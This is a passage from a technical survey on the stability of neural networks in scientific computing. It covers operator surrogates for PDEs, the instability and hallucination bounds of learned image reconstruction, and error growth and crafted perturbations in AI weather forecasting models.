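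A DeepONet has a separate weight for each sensor instead. For the same equation and viscosity, the mismatch between Sun's DeepONet and the solver extended well beyond the leading direction. Sun compared the eight most sensitive input directions of each map, using a score that is 1 if two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. The DeepONet scored 0.17 against the solver and 0.98 against its own error operator. The Fourier neural operator scored 0.999 and 0.09. Both networks model the same equation, so the comparison suggests that the network design caused the difference, but it does not show that the DeepONet's sensitive directions were the ones missing from training.

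At the lower viscosity of 0.001, about half the energy of the error operator's leading direction lay in the first two waves. The training inputs contained plenty of these waves, but the network had learned the response to them imperfectly. A lack of fine waves in the training data therefore cannot explain the largest excess gains. Only the fourth direction was noticeably finer, reaching half its energy around wave 11.

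Two further observations show that the worst perturbations have structure. As Sun trained a Burgers network on perturbations from the solver-referenced search, the search found finer and finer ripples, presumably because the network had corrected its response to the broader ones. For Navier–Stokes, Sun averaged the perturbations over 1,150 random initial states. The average closely resembled the pattern of the external force that stirs the fluid, whereas unrelated ripples would have cancelled out.

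### Whether rough perturbations occur in practice

Measurement noise contains the missing directions. If each of 100 sensors has its own independent error, the noise spreads evenly over all 100 dimensions, and on average 96% of its squared size lies outside the space of cubics. Such noise does not line up with the network's worst direction, but by the formula for random perturbations, the random gain with 100 inputs is still at least a tenth of the worst gain. For the Poisson network, the random gain is at least 0.97, while the true gain for such noise is about 0.01. By this estimate, random noise of size 0.05 would cause a relative error of at least 0.8 in the Poisson test and 0.05 in the heat test.

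Inputs from another solver may be much smoother. If a surrogate for the rod starts from a temperature curve that the solver has already evolved to time 1, its input will rarely contain fine ripples, so a large gain in those directions may never matter. Interpolating the curve from a different grid could bring ripples back.

Limiting the total size of a perturbation does not make it smooth. Sun mostly used a Euclidean limit, arguing that this gives smoother and more plausible initial states than a limit on each grid point, but the solver-referenced searches still produced fine ripples. Huang and colleagues attribute the smoothness of their Helmholtz perturbations to the choice of ten waves rather than to the norm. A test meant to represent smooth physical changes therefore has to restrict the shapes the search can use.

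Some physical inputs are not smooth, even without noise. If an engineer presses a hot rod against a cold one, the initial temperature jumps at the joint. Huang and colleagues tested their heat-equation networks on an initial temperature curve with such a jump, which the training data did not contain. The ordinary physics-informed DeepONet was less accurate on this curve than StablePDENet, their network with a penalty on excess sensitivity, even though nobody had searched for an input that would cause large errors.

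## Reconstructing images and fields from incomplete measurements

In image reconstruction, a scanner may take too few measurements to determine the image. A network then has to fill in the missing information from what it has learned about typical images.

### What the measurements leave out

An inverse problem is the task of finding the cause of a set of measurements. In the linear case, a scanner $A$ turns the image $x$ into the measurements

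$$y = Ax + e,$$

where $e$ is noise. An MRI scan is faster if it skips some of the image's Fourier coefficients. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, give the example of an image with 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels and a scan that records a quarter of the coefficients, or 16,384. This leaves 49,152 independent ways to change the image without changing any measurement. Together they span the kernel of $A$, the set of all $z$ with $Az = 0$. In MRI, the kernel consists of patterns that contain only the skipped frequencies.

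Other changes lie near the kernel, meaning they alter the measurements only slightly. They can exist even if the kernel contains only zero. For example, blurring nearly erases fine ripples, so two photographs that differ only in those ripples look almost the same once blurred.

Reconstruction can be stable despite a large kernel if the possible images are restricted. Take an image of three pixels and two measurements, $y_1 = x_1 + x_3$ and $y_2 = x_2 + x_3$. The images $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ both give the measurements $(1,1)$, so no method can tell them apart. But if at most one pixel can be non-zero, $(0,0,1)$ is the only possible answer. If two such images are a distance $D$ apart, their measurements are at least $0.61D$ apart, so small noise causes only a small error.

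Compressed sensing extends this idea to large images that are sparse, meaning they have few non-zero values after a suitable transform. One such method, total-variation minimisation, finds the image with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels among all images that match the measurements to within the noise level. For suitable $A$ and images with few jumps, its error is at most a constant times the size of the noise. Stability therefore depends on whether two plausible images can have nearly the same measurements.

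Noise in a scan does not change the patient's anatomy, so the correct answer is still $x$, whereas perturbing the initial temperature of a rod changes the true solution.

### Why accuracy can force instability

Suppose two images $x$ and $x'$ have measurements that differ by $\rho = \|Ax - Ax'\|$, and a network $G$ recovers each image to within $\eta$ from noiseless measurements. If $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, the triangle inequality gives

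$$\|x-x'\| \le \|x-G(Ax)\| + \|G(Ax)-G(Ax')\| + \|G(Ax')-x'\| \le 2\eta + L\rho,$$

and therefore

$$L \ge \frac{\|x-x'\| - 2\eta}{\rho}.$$

Suppose the images are a distance 1 apart, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.001$. The two errors add up to at most 0.1, so the outputs differ by at least 0.9 although the inputs differ by only 0.001. Therefore $L$ is at least 900.

The same inequality limits the accuracy of a stable network. For this pair of images, the larger of the two errors is at least $(1 - 0.001L)/2$:

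| Lipschitz constant | Smallest possible value of the larger error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.495 |
| 100 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 0.25 |
| 900 | 0.05 |

The argument doesn't depend on any property of neural networks, so it applies to every reconstruction method. If the two images have identical measurements, the method produces the same output for both, and that output is at least 0.5 away from one of them, whatever the value of $L$.

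The network has no excess sensitivity between these two inputs. The true gain between them is 1,000, so a perfect solver for noiseless measurements would be even more sensitive than the network. The problem itself is ill-conditioned, like the string near resonance. Noise causes the large error, because noise of size 0.001 can turn the measurements of $x$ into exactly those of $x'$. The accurate network then returns nearly $x'$, with an error of at least 0.95. Another method could return the average of the two images and be wrong by 0.5 in both cases, and no method can guarantee a smaller error for both images.

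Gottschling and colleagues prove a local version of the bound, in which a single number $\eta$ limits both the reconstruction errors for two images and the difference between their measurements. If the images are a distance of 1 apart and $\eta = 0.001$, the Lipschitz constant near $Ax$ must be at least 998. Their theorem also covers a network that recovers $x$ well but returns a very different image $x''$ from almost the same measurements. If the true image has barely changed, most of the change in the network's output does not correspond to any change in the true image.

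Ordinary training reduces $\eta$ for every training image. If two of those images differ substantially but have nearly the same measurements, the network can fit both closely only if small changes in its input cause large changes in its output.

Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2022), in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, study problems such as deblurring, in which there are at least as many measurements as unknowns and the kernel contains only zero. They define $\eta$ as the largest error on noiseless measurements of any admissible image, and measure stability by

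$$C_\varepsilon = \sup_{x,\ \|e\|\le\varepsilon} \frac{\|G(Ax+e)-x\| - \eta}{\|e\|}.$$

This is the largest growth in error beyond $\eta$ per unit of noise, and they call a method stable if it is below 1. Their trade-off theorem concerns noise $\tilde e$ that turns the measurements of one admissible image into those of another:

$$C_\varepsilon \ge \frac{\|A^\dagger \tilde e\| - 2\eta}{\|\tilde e\|}.$$

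The pseudo-inverse $A^\dagger$ recovers an image exactly from noiseless measurements, so $A^\dagger\tilde e$ is the difference between the two images. The right side is therefore the same expression as in the bound on $L$.

If every array of pixel values is allowed as an image, the bound becomes $1/\sigma - 2\eta/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of $A$. With $\sigma = 0.001$ and noise of up to 0.01, a stable method must have an $\eta$ of about 5, which is 500 times the noise. The pseudo-inverse has $\eta = 0$ but can amplify noise 1,000 times, while a method that always returns the average image is unaffected by noise but useless. Real photographs and scans are a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays, and the trade-off may be much milder if no two of these real images differ by something that $A$ nearly erases.

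### How false details arise

In imaging, a hallucination is a realistic-looking detail in the reconstruction that is absent from the true image. It can occur even in a stable network. Let $x_{\mathrm{det}}$ be a detail, such as a small lesion, whose measurements have size at most $\delta$. Suppose a network recovers the image with the lesion, $x + x_{\mathrm{det}}$, to within $\delta$. Now give it the measurements of the image without the lesion, plus noise of up to $\delta$. This input is within $2\delta$ of the earlier one, so the output moves by at most $2L\delta$ and stays within

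$$(1+2L)\,\delta$$

of the image with the lesion. With $L = 10$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the network draws the false lesion to within 0.021. Gottschling and colleagues call this detail transfer. It can also work in reverse, so that a network trained on the healthy image removes a real lesion.

To demonstrate the effect, a network was trained to recover a brain image from 20% of its Fourier coefficients. The image contained two artificial details, a Mickey Mouse figure that lay in the kernel of the measurement operator and a thumb that changed the measurements substantially. When given measurements of the brain without either detail, the network added Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. In a similar CT experiment with 50 scan angles, a network added the letters "SIAM" to a clean image. These experiments confirm the mechanism, but they do not show how often it occurs after ordinary training, because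 the added details were chosen to be nearly invisible to the scanner.

A further theorem shows that if a network is accurate on a whole set of images, which may include both the training and test sets, then for any nearly invisible detail there are infinitely many larger classes of images on which the network hallucinates with high probability. One can build such a class by adding copies of the training images with the detail subtracted, because the network restores the detail in every copy. If the original images make up at most a fraction $q$ of the class, the network hallucinates with probability at least $1-q$.

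The result shows that low test error cannot rule out hallucinations, but the class is constructed to make the network fail. Whether real brain scans form such a class is an empirical question. The same theorem gives an algorithm that avoids these hallucinations by using knowledge of the class and choosing a different network for each set of measurements.

### Tests on six published networks

Antun and colleagues tested six networks in three ways. They searched for a tiny change $r$ to the image that moved the network's output as far as possible from its original reconstruction. They inserted small, clearly visible details, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT". They also varied the number of measurements. The table summarises the results they report.

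| Network | Measurements | Tiny crafted change | Small added detail | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% of coefficients | Severe distortion | Recovered | Not possible |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | Not described | Blurred | Worse image |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | Severe distortion | Recovered | Better image |
| MRI-VN | MRI with 15 receiver coils, 15% | Severe distortion | Partly degraded | No improvement |
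| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines, trained on ellipses | Not described | Lost | Much worse image |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines, trained on medical images | Clear artefacts, but less unstable | Not described | Worse image |

The smallest crafted change to Deep MRI's input was invisible to the eye but produced an artefact that could pass for anatomy, while the largest obviously distorted the reconstructed image. AUTOMAP's reconstructions gradually lost a heart-shaped detail as the perturbation grew. They appeared to contain ordinary scanner noise, so a radiologist might not suspect a failure.

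As a check, Antun and colleagues ran sparsity-based methods on the same perturbed measurements and got good images. But they had searched for perturbations that maximised the change in each network's output, and a perturbation made for one method may be harmless to another. This comparison therefore cannot show that the sparsity-based methods have a smaller worst-case error.

### What random noise can do

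Antun and colleagues added random noise to one of the Deep MRI perturbations. The noise had a quarter of the perturbation's length, and the artefact remained, so harmful perturbations occupy a region rather than a single point. Gottschling and colleagues prove more generally that, under the conditions of their instability theorem, any noise whose probability density is positive everywhere has a positive probability of causing a large change in the output.

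That probability may be extremely small. With 16,384 independent real measurements, the typical component of zero-mean noise along any chosen direction is 1/128 of the noise's total length. The theorem also provides Gaussian noise with a small mean that causes a failure with probability as close to 1 as desired. Such noise can be centred on the harmful perturbation, with very little spread, but there is no reason to expect ordinary scanner noise to have that mean.

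Gottschling and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem does not specify the size of the variance. They prove another result for noise whose variance shrinks as the number of measurements grows. In that result, the probability of failure approaches 1 when the mean of the noise is already close to the harmful perturbation.

Their examples have similar limits. In one, zero-mean Gaussian noise caused Deep MRI to remove a feature, but a single example does not show how often this happens. In another, AUTOMAP produced severe artefacts under noise whose mean came from perturbations crafted for a different image. This shows that a perturbation direction that harms the reconstruction of one image can also harm that of another, but not that zero-mean noise is likely to produce a perturbation in that direction.

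### Networks as robust as a classical method

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, ran a separate search against each method. They trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimisation on five tasks:

| Task | Measurements | Unknowns | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant signals | 100 | 256 | 200,000 |
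| Handwritten digits | 300 | 784 | 60,000 |
| Images of ellipses, MRI-type measurements | 10,941 | 65,536 | 25,000 |
| Images of ellipses, CT with 60 views | 21,780 | 65,536 | 25,000 |
| Knee MRI | 17,178 | 102,400 | about 17,000 |

The networks ranged from a U-Net, which cleaned up a simple initial reconstruction, to an iterative design that repeatedly adjusted the image to fit the measurements. Genzel and colleagues used PGD with several random starts to search for noise, within a limit on its total size, that would maximise the reconstruction's distance from the true image. They attacked total variation in the same way by differentiating through the steps of its optimisation algorithm. They also tuned total variation to each noise level, which gave it an advantage.

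One study found that, in every task, some networks were at least as robust to crafted noise as total variation. These networks were also more accurate under moderate or strong random noise. Crafted noise did more harm than random noise of the same size, but the gap was similar for the networks and total variation. On the ellipse images, the networks' errors were almost imperceptible with up to 3% crafted noise for MRI-type measurements and up to 1% for CT.

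At the highest noise levels, the networks produced false ellipses. Genzel and colleagues applied total variation to the same perturbed measurements, and the false ellipses appeared there too. The search had put traces of real ellipses into the measurements, so the networks were responding to information in their input. On the knee scans, strong crafted noise produced tiny vessel-like structures in the outer fat but left the central region, which matters most medically, largely unchanged.

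Noise in the training data was important for stability. Genzel and colleagues used jittering, which adds fresh Gaussian noise of varying strength to the measurements in each pass through the data. When they trained the iterative network on handwritten digits without jittering, its error rose sharply once the crafted noise reached about 15%. Noiseless training can teach a network an accurate but unstable rule. This can also happen with real scans, because researchers often make the training image from a full scan and then delete some of that scan's measurements, so the remaining measurements match the image exactly, including its noise.

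Gottschling and colleagues found the same effect when they trained three versions of an iterative network on about 17% of the Fourier coefficients. The version trained without noise was the most accurate on clean measurements and the least stable, while the version trained with strong noise was the least accurate and the most stable. Training with noise trades accuracy for stability, so the robustness that Genzel and colleagues measured is compatible with the kernel argument.

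Genzel and colleagues suggest that the networks in the earlier tests were unstable partly because their training had not accounted for noise. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Antun and colleagues state that AUTOMAP's training measurements contained white noise. The two studies also differed in the amount of noise, the network design and the data. Genzel and colleagues do not claim that every network is stable.

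### When a stable network exists and when training can find it

*Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (Lerma Pineda and Petersen, 2022) proves that, for some inverse problems, there are networks that reduce noise. It assumes that the unknown has only $d$ degrees of freedom and that the $D$ measurements, with $D$ larger than $d$, determine it stably. The possible noiseless measurements then form a $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space. Random noise spreads over all $D$ directions, but only the part along the surface resembles a change in the unknown. A network that projects its input onto the surface removes the rest of the noise.

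For sufficiently small Gaussian noise, the mean squared change in the output is at most a constant times $d/D$ times the mean squared size of the noise. With $d = 10$ degrees of freedom and $D = 1{,}000$ measurements, $d/D$ is 0.01, which reduces the typical change in the output tenfold. The constant depends on how sensitive the true inverse is, and it could cancel this reduction in an ill-conditioned problem. The result applies to random noise, so the same factor does not bound the change caused by a crafted perturbation.

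Lerma Pineda and Petersen apply the theory to problems such as finding the stiffness of a beam from its deflection. They also prove that training on randomly perturbed measurements can yield a network with this property, because the perturbations add training inputs in directions that clean measurements do not cover. The proof does not guarantee that gradient-based training will find such a network, but it did in many of their numerical experiments.

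Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, show that the existence of a good network does not always help. They construct well-conditioned problems for which accurate networks exist, but no training algorithm can compute one to the desired accuracy. For any whole numbers $K > 2$ and $M$, there are problems with all of these properties:

- No algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can compute a network correct to $K$ digits with probability above one half.
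- An algorithm can achieve $K-1$ digits, but any algorithm that does so needs arbitrarily many training examples.
- An algorithm can achieve $K-2$ digits with at most $M$ examples.

For $K = 3$, one correct digit is easy to obtain, two can require unlimited data and three are impossible. A larger network or a better optimiser cannot overcome this limit. But the theorem concerns specially constructed problems, so it does not imply that training must fail on a given MRI task. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) notes that the same line of work also proves that suitable algorithms exist under certain conditions, including Fourier imaging from sparse data.

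### Diffusion models and the current dispute

Researchers still disagree about whether trained networks are less stable than classical methods. According to the review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, Darestani and colleagues found that sparsity-based methods are also sensitive to small perturbations and that networks were more robust. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reports the opposite of Genzel and colleagues' finding for two common MRI networks, a U-Net and a variational network. It searched for perturbations that would insert a specific false detail instead of maximising the total error. The paper concludes that there is still no consensus.

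Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. A small false lesion may barely affect the total error, so a network can match total variation on that measure and still be vulnerable to a targeted search. The evidence does not support a general claim that networks are unstable or that they are as safe as classical methods, though the kernel bound holds in either case.

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a realistic image in many small steps, can produce several different reconstructions from one set of measurements. Users can treat the variation among them as a sign of uncertainty. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) extend the kernel argument to such methods. They consider the feasible set, which contains every plausible image that could have produced the measurements within the noise limit. Its diameter is the largest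 distance between two of these images.

If a diffusion model returns only plausible images that agree with the measurements, no transferred detail can be larger than the greatest diameter over all possible measurements. But if its samples are too similar to one another, it will transfer some details that are small relative to the diameter. Suppose the same measurements fit one image with a lesion and one without. If every sample contains the lesion, they are all wrong for a healthy patient. Samples of both kinds would reveal the ambiguity, although only another measurement could resolve it. The spread of the samples is therefore a reliable warning only if the model has learned the range of plausible images correctly.

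Iagaru and colleagues also give algorithms that estimate the diameter from example images and the scanner model, without access to the true image. The estimates converge to the correct value under suitable sampling assumptions, but they can be too small if the examples lack a rare lesion.

False details are a practical concern even without a crafted perturbation. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a learned reconstruction method for accelerated MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences, yet 84.8% contained new artefacts, some of which could be mistaken for disease. The standard scans used for comparison had more measurements, so these figures reflect the effects of both the network and the faster scan.

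## Forecasts made by applying a network repeatedly

In a rollout, an error in one step perturbs the input to the next. A ten-day AIFS forecast takes 40 six-hour steps. If each step enlarges earlier errors a little, the forecast can fail even though each step is accurate on its own.

### How errors build up

Let $S$ and $G$ now stand for one time step of the true system and of the network. The true states follow $x_{n+1} = S(x_n)$ and the network's states follow $y_{n+1} = G(y_n)$. The difference between them after one more step is

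$$y_{n+1} - x_{n+1} = \big[G(y_n) - G(x_n)\big] + \big[G(x_n) - S(x_n)\big].$$

The first bracket is the network's response to the error it already had. If the network's gain is at most $L$ and the existing error has size $e_n$, this response is at most $Le_n$. The second bracket is the new error that the network would make from the correct state. If that is at most $\eta$, then $e_{n+1} \le Le_n + \eta$. Applying this $n$ times gives

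$$e_n \le L^n e_0 + \eta\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1}) = L^n e_0 + \eta\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}.$$

When $L$ is 1, the last term is $n\eta$. The table shows the bound for a perfect initial state ($e_0 = 0$) and a new error of 0.001 at each step.

| Gain per step | Bound after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.010 |
| 1.0 | 0.050 |
| 1.1 | 1.16 |
| 1.2 | 45 |

With a gain of 1.1 per step, the total error can be more than 1,000 times the error made in one step. Over half of it comes from the first eight steps, because those errors have the most time to grow.

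The bound assumes the new errors all reinforce one another. If they instead have random signs and a typical size of 0.001, the total for a gain of 1.1 is typically about 0.26. In a system whose states stay within limits, such as the atmosphere, the error also stops growing once the forecast is no closer to the truth than an unrelated state.

The same difference can be split in another way:

$$y_{n+1} - x_{n+1} = \big[S(y_n) - S(x_n)\big] + \big[G(y_n) - S(y_n)\big].$$

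The gain is now that of the true system, but the new error is the network's error at $y_n$, a state the network produced. A one-step test doesn't measure this error, because its inputs come from the training distribution. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026) explains that the inputs in a rollout gradually leave that distribution, which makes the errors accumulate faster.

### Chaos and the correct growth rate

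A gain above 1 can be correct. A system is chaotic if tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially on average, even though the states themselves stay within limits. The growth rate is the largest Lyapunov exponent,

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\|\delta(t)\|}{\|\delta(0)\|},$$

where $\delta(t)$ is an infinitesimal difference between two true trajectories. There are as many exponents as variables, because differences grow in some directions and shrink in others. Lorenz's 1963 model of convection has three variables and exponents of about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. In one unit of time, a difference becomes about 2.5 times as large in the growing direction and two million times smaller in the shrinking one.

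If a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches $e_{\max}$, it stays useful for about $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(e_{\max}/e_0)$. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) points out that this limit applies to every deterministic weather model, learned or physics-based.

A good surrogate should therefore amplify differences at the true rate. Suppose the true gain is 1.10 per step, so that a difference of 0.001 grows to 0.117 in 50 steps. A surrogate with a gain of 1.15 turns the same difference into 1.08, while one with a gain of 1.05 turns it into 0.011, so its forecasts seem more certain than they should. An error of about 5% in the gain per step makes the difference after 50 steps wrong by a factor of roughly ten, although after one step it was wrong by only 0.00005.

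A surrogate can also have the right gain near the training data and still drift away from that data. The true system may shrink departures from its usual states, as the Lorenz model does in its third direction. If the network enlarges them instead, the rollout moves into states where training has not constrained the network.

### Low test error with the wrong long-run behaviour

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, found such failures in networks with low test error. One fully connected network, trained on 10,000 points from the Lorenz model, had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points, but its long forecasts visited states in the wrong proportions.

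They then trained the same kinds of networks to match the true system's Jacobian as well as its output, by adding a penalty on $\|J_G - J_S\|^2$ at every training point. The table compares the two kinds of training. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the distribution of states in a long rollout is from the true distribution.

| Network | Training | Wasserstein distance | Error in the three exponents | Error in the average state |
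|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Output only | 18.97 | 9.70 | 15.22 |
| Fully connected | Output and Jacobian | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Residual network | Output only | 1.36 | 10.85 | 0.78 |
| Residual network | Output and Jacobian | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Fourier neural operator | Output only | 10.54 | 22.16 | 9.43 |
| Fourier neural operator | Output and Jacobian | 1.31 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

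The residual network trained only on output visited roughly the right states, but its exponents were as wrong as those of the fully connected network. A rollout can therefore look realistic even when the network's response to perturbations is wrong.

For the best network trained on output alone, the exponent for the growing direction was close to the true 0.9, and most of the error was in the exponent for the shrinking direction. A likely reason is that the training points hardly vary in the shrinking directions, because the states of a chaotic system tend to form a very thin set there (*Watch your neighbors*, 2026). Matching Jacobians during training supplies the missing information about those directions.

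Jacobian matching also helped on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic equation that Park and colleagues represented with 127 variables. The best network trained on output alone got only 2 of the first 64 Lyapunov exponents within 10% of their true values, while the best Jacobian-matched network got more than half.

Their theoretical explanation uses shadowing. In a suitable class of chaotic systems, if a network stays close to the true system in both output and Jacobian, some true trajectory follows each of the network's trajectories closely. The network's long-run averages are right if that true trajectory is typical, but it may be one that the system almost never takes. This happened with a modified tent map, a simple system for which networks matched the Jacobian well and still had the wrong statistics. The theorem also assumes that the network remains accurate at the states it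 reaches in its own rollout, so it does not rule out drift.

The Jacobian takes a lot of computation to obtain for large systems. A global weather state on a one-degree grid has about 5 million values, so its full Jacobian would have 25 trillion entries. *Watch your neighbors* uses nearby states in the data instead. It obtained more accurate exponents from noisy data than the two methods it was compared with. *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* (2026) supervises only selected derivatives, which slowed the growth of error in rollouts of a turbulent-flow model.

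### Weather models that respond too little

In the atmosphere, very small errors grow faster than large ones. They grow quickly in thunderstorms and other convection, spread outwards, and reach the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Meteorologists who study this faster growth call it the butterfly effect, and it limits forecasts more strictly than ordinary chaos does. If small errors grew at a constant rate, as in ordinary chaos, each halving of the initial error would extend a forecast by the same amount. When smaller errors grow faster, each halving gains less time. For example, if the first halving gained one day, the next gained half a day, the next a quarter of a day, and so on, the total gain could never exceed two days.

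In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested Pangu-Weather, a network trained on 39 years of reconstructed past weather. They ran it from five slightly different starting states, first with differences that matched the uncertainty in ECMWF's estimate of the current atmosphere, then with differences 0.1% of that size. They ran the physics-based model ICON in the same way for comparison. They measured the spread using the difference energy, which is the variance of the wind across the five forecasts.

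When the initial differences were full-size, the two models roughly agreed, and after three days Pangu's difference energy was about half of ICON's. When the initial differences were tiny, ICON's difference energy grew rapidly within hours, while Pangu's grew only 3.1-fold in three days and ended five orders of magnitude below ICON's. Difference energy is a squared quantity, so Pangu's wind differences were about 300 times too small. Their geographical pattern was also nearly the same as in the full-size case, so Pangu responded almost like a linear map.

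This result has held up in newer models. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), they repeated the test with six models:

- Pangu and Aurora, a much larger model that had also trained on forecasts and climate simulations, showed no fast initial growth.
- FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, a hybrid of a physical solver and a network, showed some fast growth on graphics processors (GPUs) but none on ordinary processors (CPUs).
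- GraphCast came closest to ICON on a GPU, but on a CPU the spread was about five times smaller.
- GenCast, a diffusion model from Google, showed a weak acceleration on a GPU, and they could not run it on a CPU.

The fast growth was numerical noise. GPUs round numbers more coarsely in these models, and the rounding errors can be larger than the perturbation under test. In ICON, the early differences appeared where it was raining, whereas the noise was spread evenly over the map. A large difference between two outputs can therefore come from rounding errors rather than from the difference between the inputs, and running the model on other hardware is a useful check.

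When Selz and Craig made the initial differences smaller and smaller, the range of ICON's forecasts approached a limit of 12–13 days. The range of Pangu's and Aurora's forecasts kept increasing at a constant rate, as if the weather had no such limit. After the first two days, however, the difference energy doubled about once a day in all the models.

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models that add randomness internally to produce a range of forecasts. In all four, the differences between forecasts moved from small to large scales over time, as they should. At a scale of about 400 km, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of the expected difference energy, which then failed to grow towards the correct level. The other three (AIFS-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and GenCast) began at that level, so their behaviour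 at this scale is weak evidence of how they would amplify a tiny difference. The test used only one starting date.

### Why the fast growth is missing

Selz and Craig suspect that the training data cause the network's weak reaction to tiny perturbations. The reconstructed weather states in these data contain errors about 1,000 times as large as the perturbations. A network trained on squared or absolute error learns to predict something like an average over these uncertain states, so training doesn't teach it to react strongly to a much smaller change.

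Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also trace the problem to the training data, but to missing scales rather than errors. They used a version of the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified model with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, and trained twelve networks with the same design and loss on solver output, which had no observation errors. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had a largest Lyapunov exponent about eight times too small. It was still chaotic, but it lacked the butterfly effect. A network trained on every variable at every solver step had nearly the right exponents and amplified tiny differences quickly, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than the first network's.

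A similar trade-off appeared in Pangu, which has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. The 24-hour network made useful forecasts for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues used the 1-hour network for every step, small differences grew rapidly, but useful forecasts lasted only 2.0 days. Part of that loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which adds its own error. The spread at the finest scales also became larger than physically possible, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not regard the network's fast growth of differences as the true butterfly effect.

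A gain that is too small can thus make a forecast more accurate, because it limits the growth of the network's own errors. Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms routine forecasts, since the effect would dominate only if the uncertainty in the starting state fell to about a tenth of its present level. But they think it could matter in rare situations, such as heavy storms over North America.

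It matters more when researchers use these models to study the limits of prediction. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week limit. They used the weather that later occurred to run a gradient search for changes to the starting state that would make GraphCast's forecast more accurate. Searches for crafted perturbations use a similar method to increase the error. Over 732 starting times, the error after ten days fell by 86% on average, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days.

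When they gave the same starting states to Pangu, the improvement peaked at 21% on the fourth day. Much of the benefit was therefore specific to GraphCast, and the changes had probably compensated for some of its errors. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. This narrowed the gap between the two average improvements from 64% to 10%. Even so, a model in which small errors do not grow quickly is weak evidence that such growth does not limit real forecasts. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question.

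### Crafted weather observations

A model that responds weakly to tiny, ordinary differences in its input can still be vulnerable to crafted ones. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, searched for small changes to GenCast's starting state that would produce a false forecast of extreme weather two days later. They chose 100 populated places and dates in 2022.

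They compared the changes with the background error, which is the difference between a short-range forecast and the state that forecasters estimate after new observations arrive. The increase in noise was at most 0.25% of this error's standard deviation. They estimate this is less than the average weather satellite contributes to the observation error.

| Target | Average change in the forecast at the limit | Noise needed for an extreme forecast |
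|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 30.7 m/s | About 0.08% |
| Temperature | 24.6 °C | About 0.08% |
| Rain in 12 hours | 221 mm | Less than 0.05% |

The wind change alone is comparable to the peak winds of a weak hurricane. Other perturbations hid real events. One removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan from the forecast, and another moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Even a statistical test given the exact normal noise level would have flagged only about 3% of the perturbations needed to produce forecasts of extreme wind or temperature, and 0.2% of those for rain.

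GenCast was also one of the models in which Selz and Craig found that tiny differences grew little. The two findings are compatible because, with 5 million inputs, the worst gain can be up to about 2,200 times the gain in a random direction. The two tests used different grids and measured perturbation size differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

Imgrund and colleagues did not run a physics-based model from the perturbed state, so their results do not show how much of the sensitivity is the atmosphere's own and how much the network added. Still, a change of 24.6 °C within two days is hard to explain as the atmosphere's natural response to such a small disturbance.

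The search also used full access to the network and changed the gridded starting state directly. A false satellite reading would first be combined with many other observations, which could weaken or reshape the perturbation. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) also moved AI weather forecasts towards chosen targets, using smooth perturbations confined to certain regions and variables. Zhang and colleagues had earlier applied FGSM to FourCastNet.

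### Spectral bias and unstable rollouts

Rollouts can also fail without any perturbation. One cause is spectral bias, the tendency of training to fit broad patterns better than fine ones. In most flows, the fine patterns carry little energy, so a squared-error loss gives them little weight. If a fine ripple has 1% of the amplitude of the main pattern, a network that leaves it out has a relative squared error of 0.01%.

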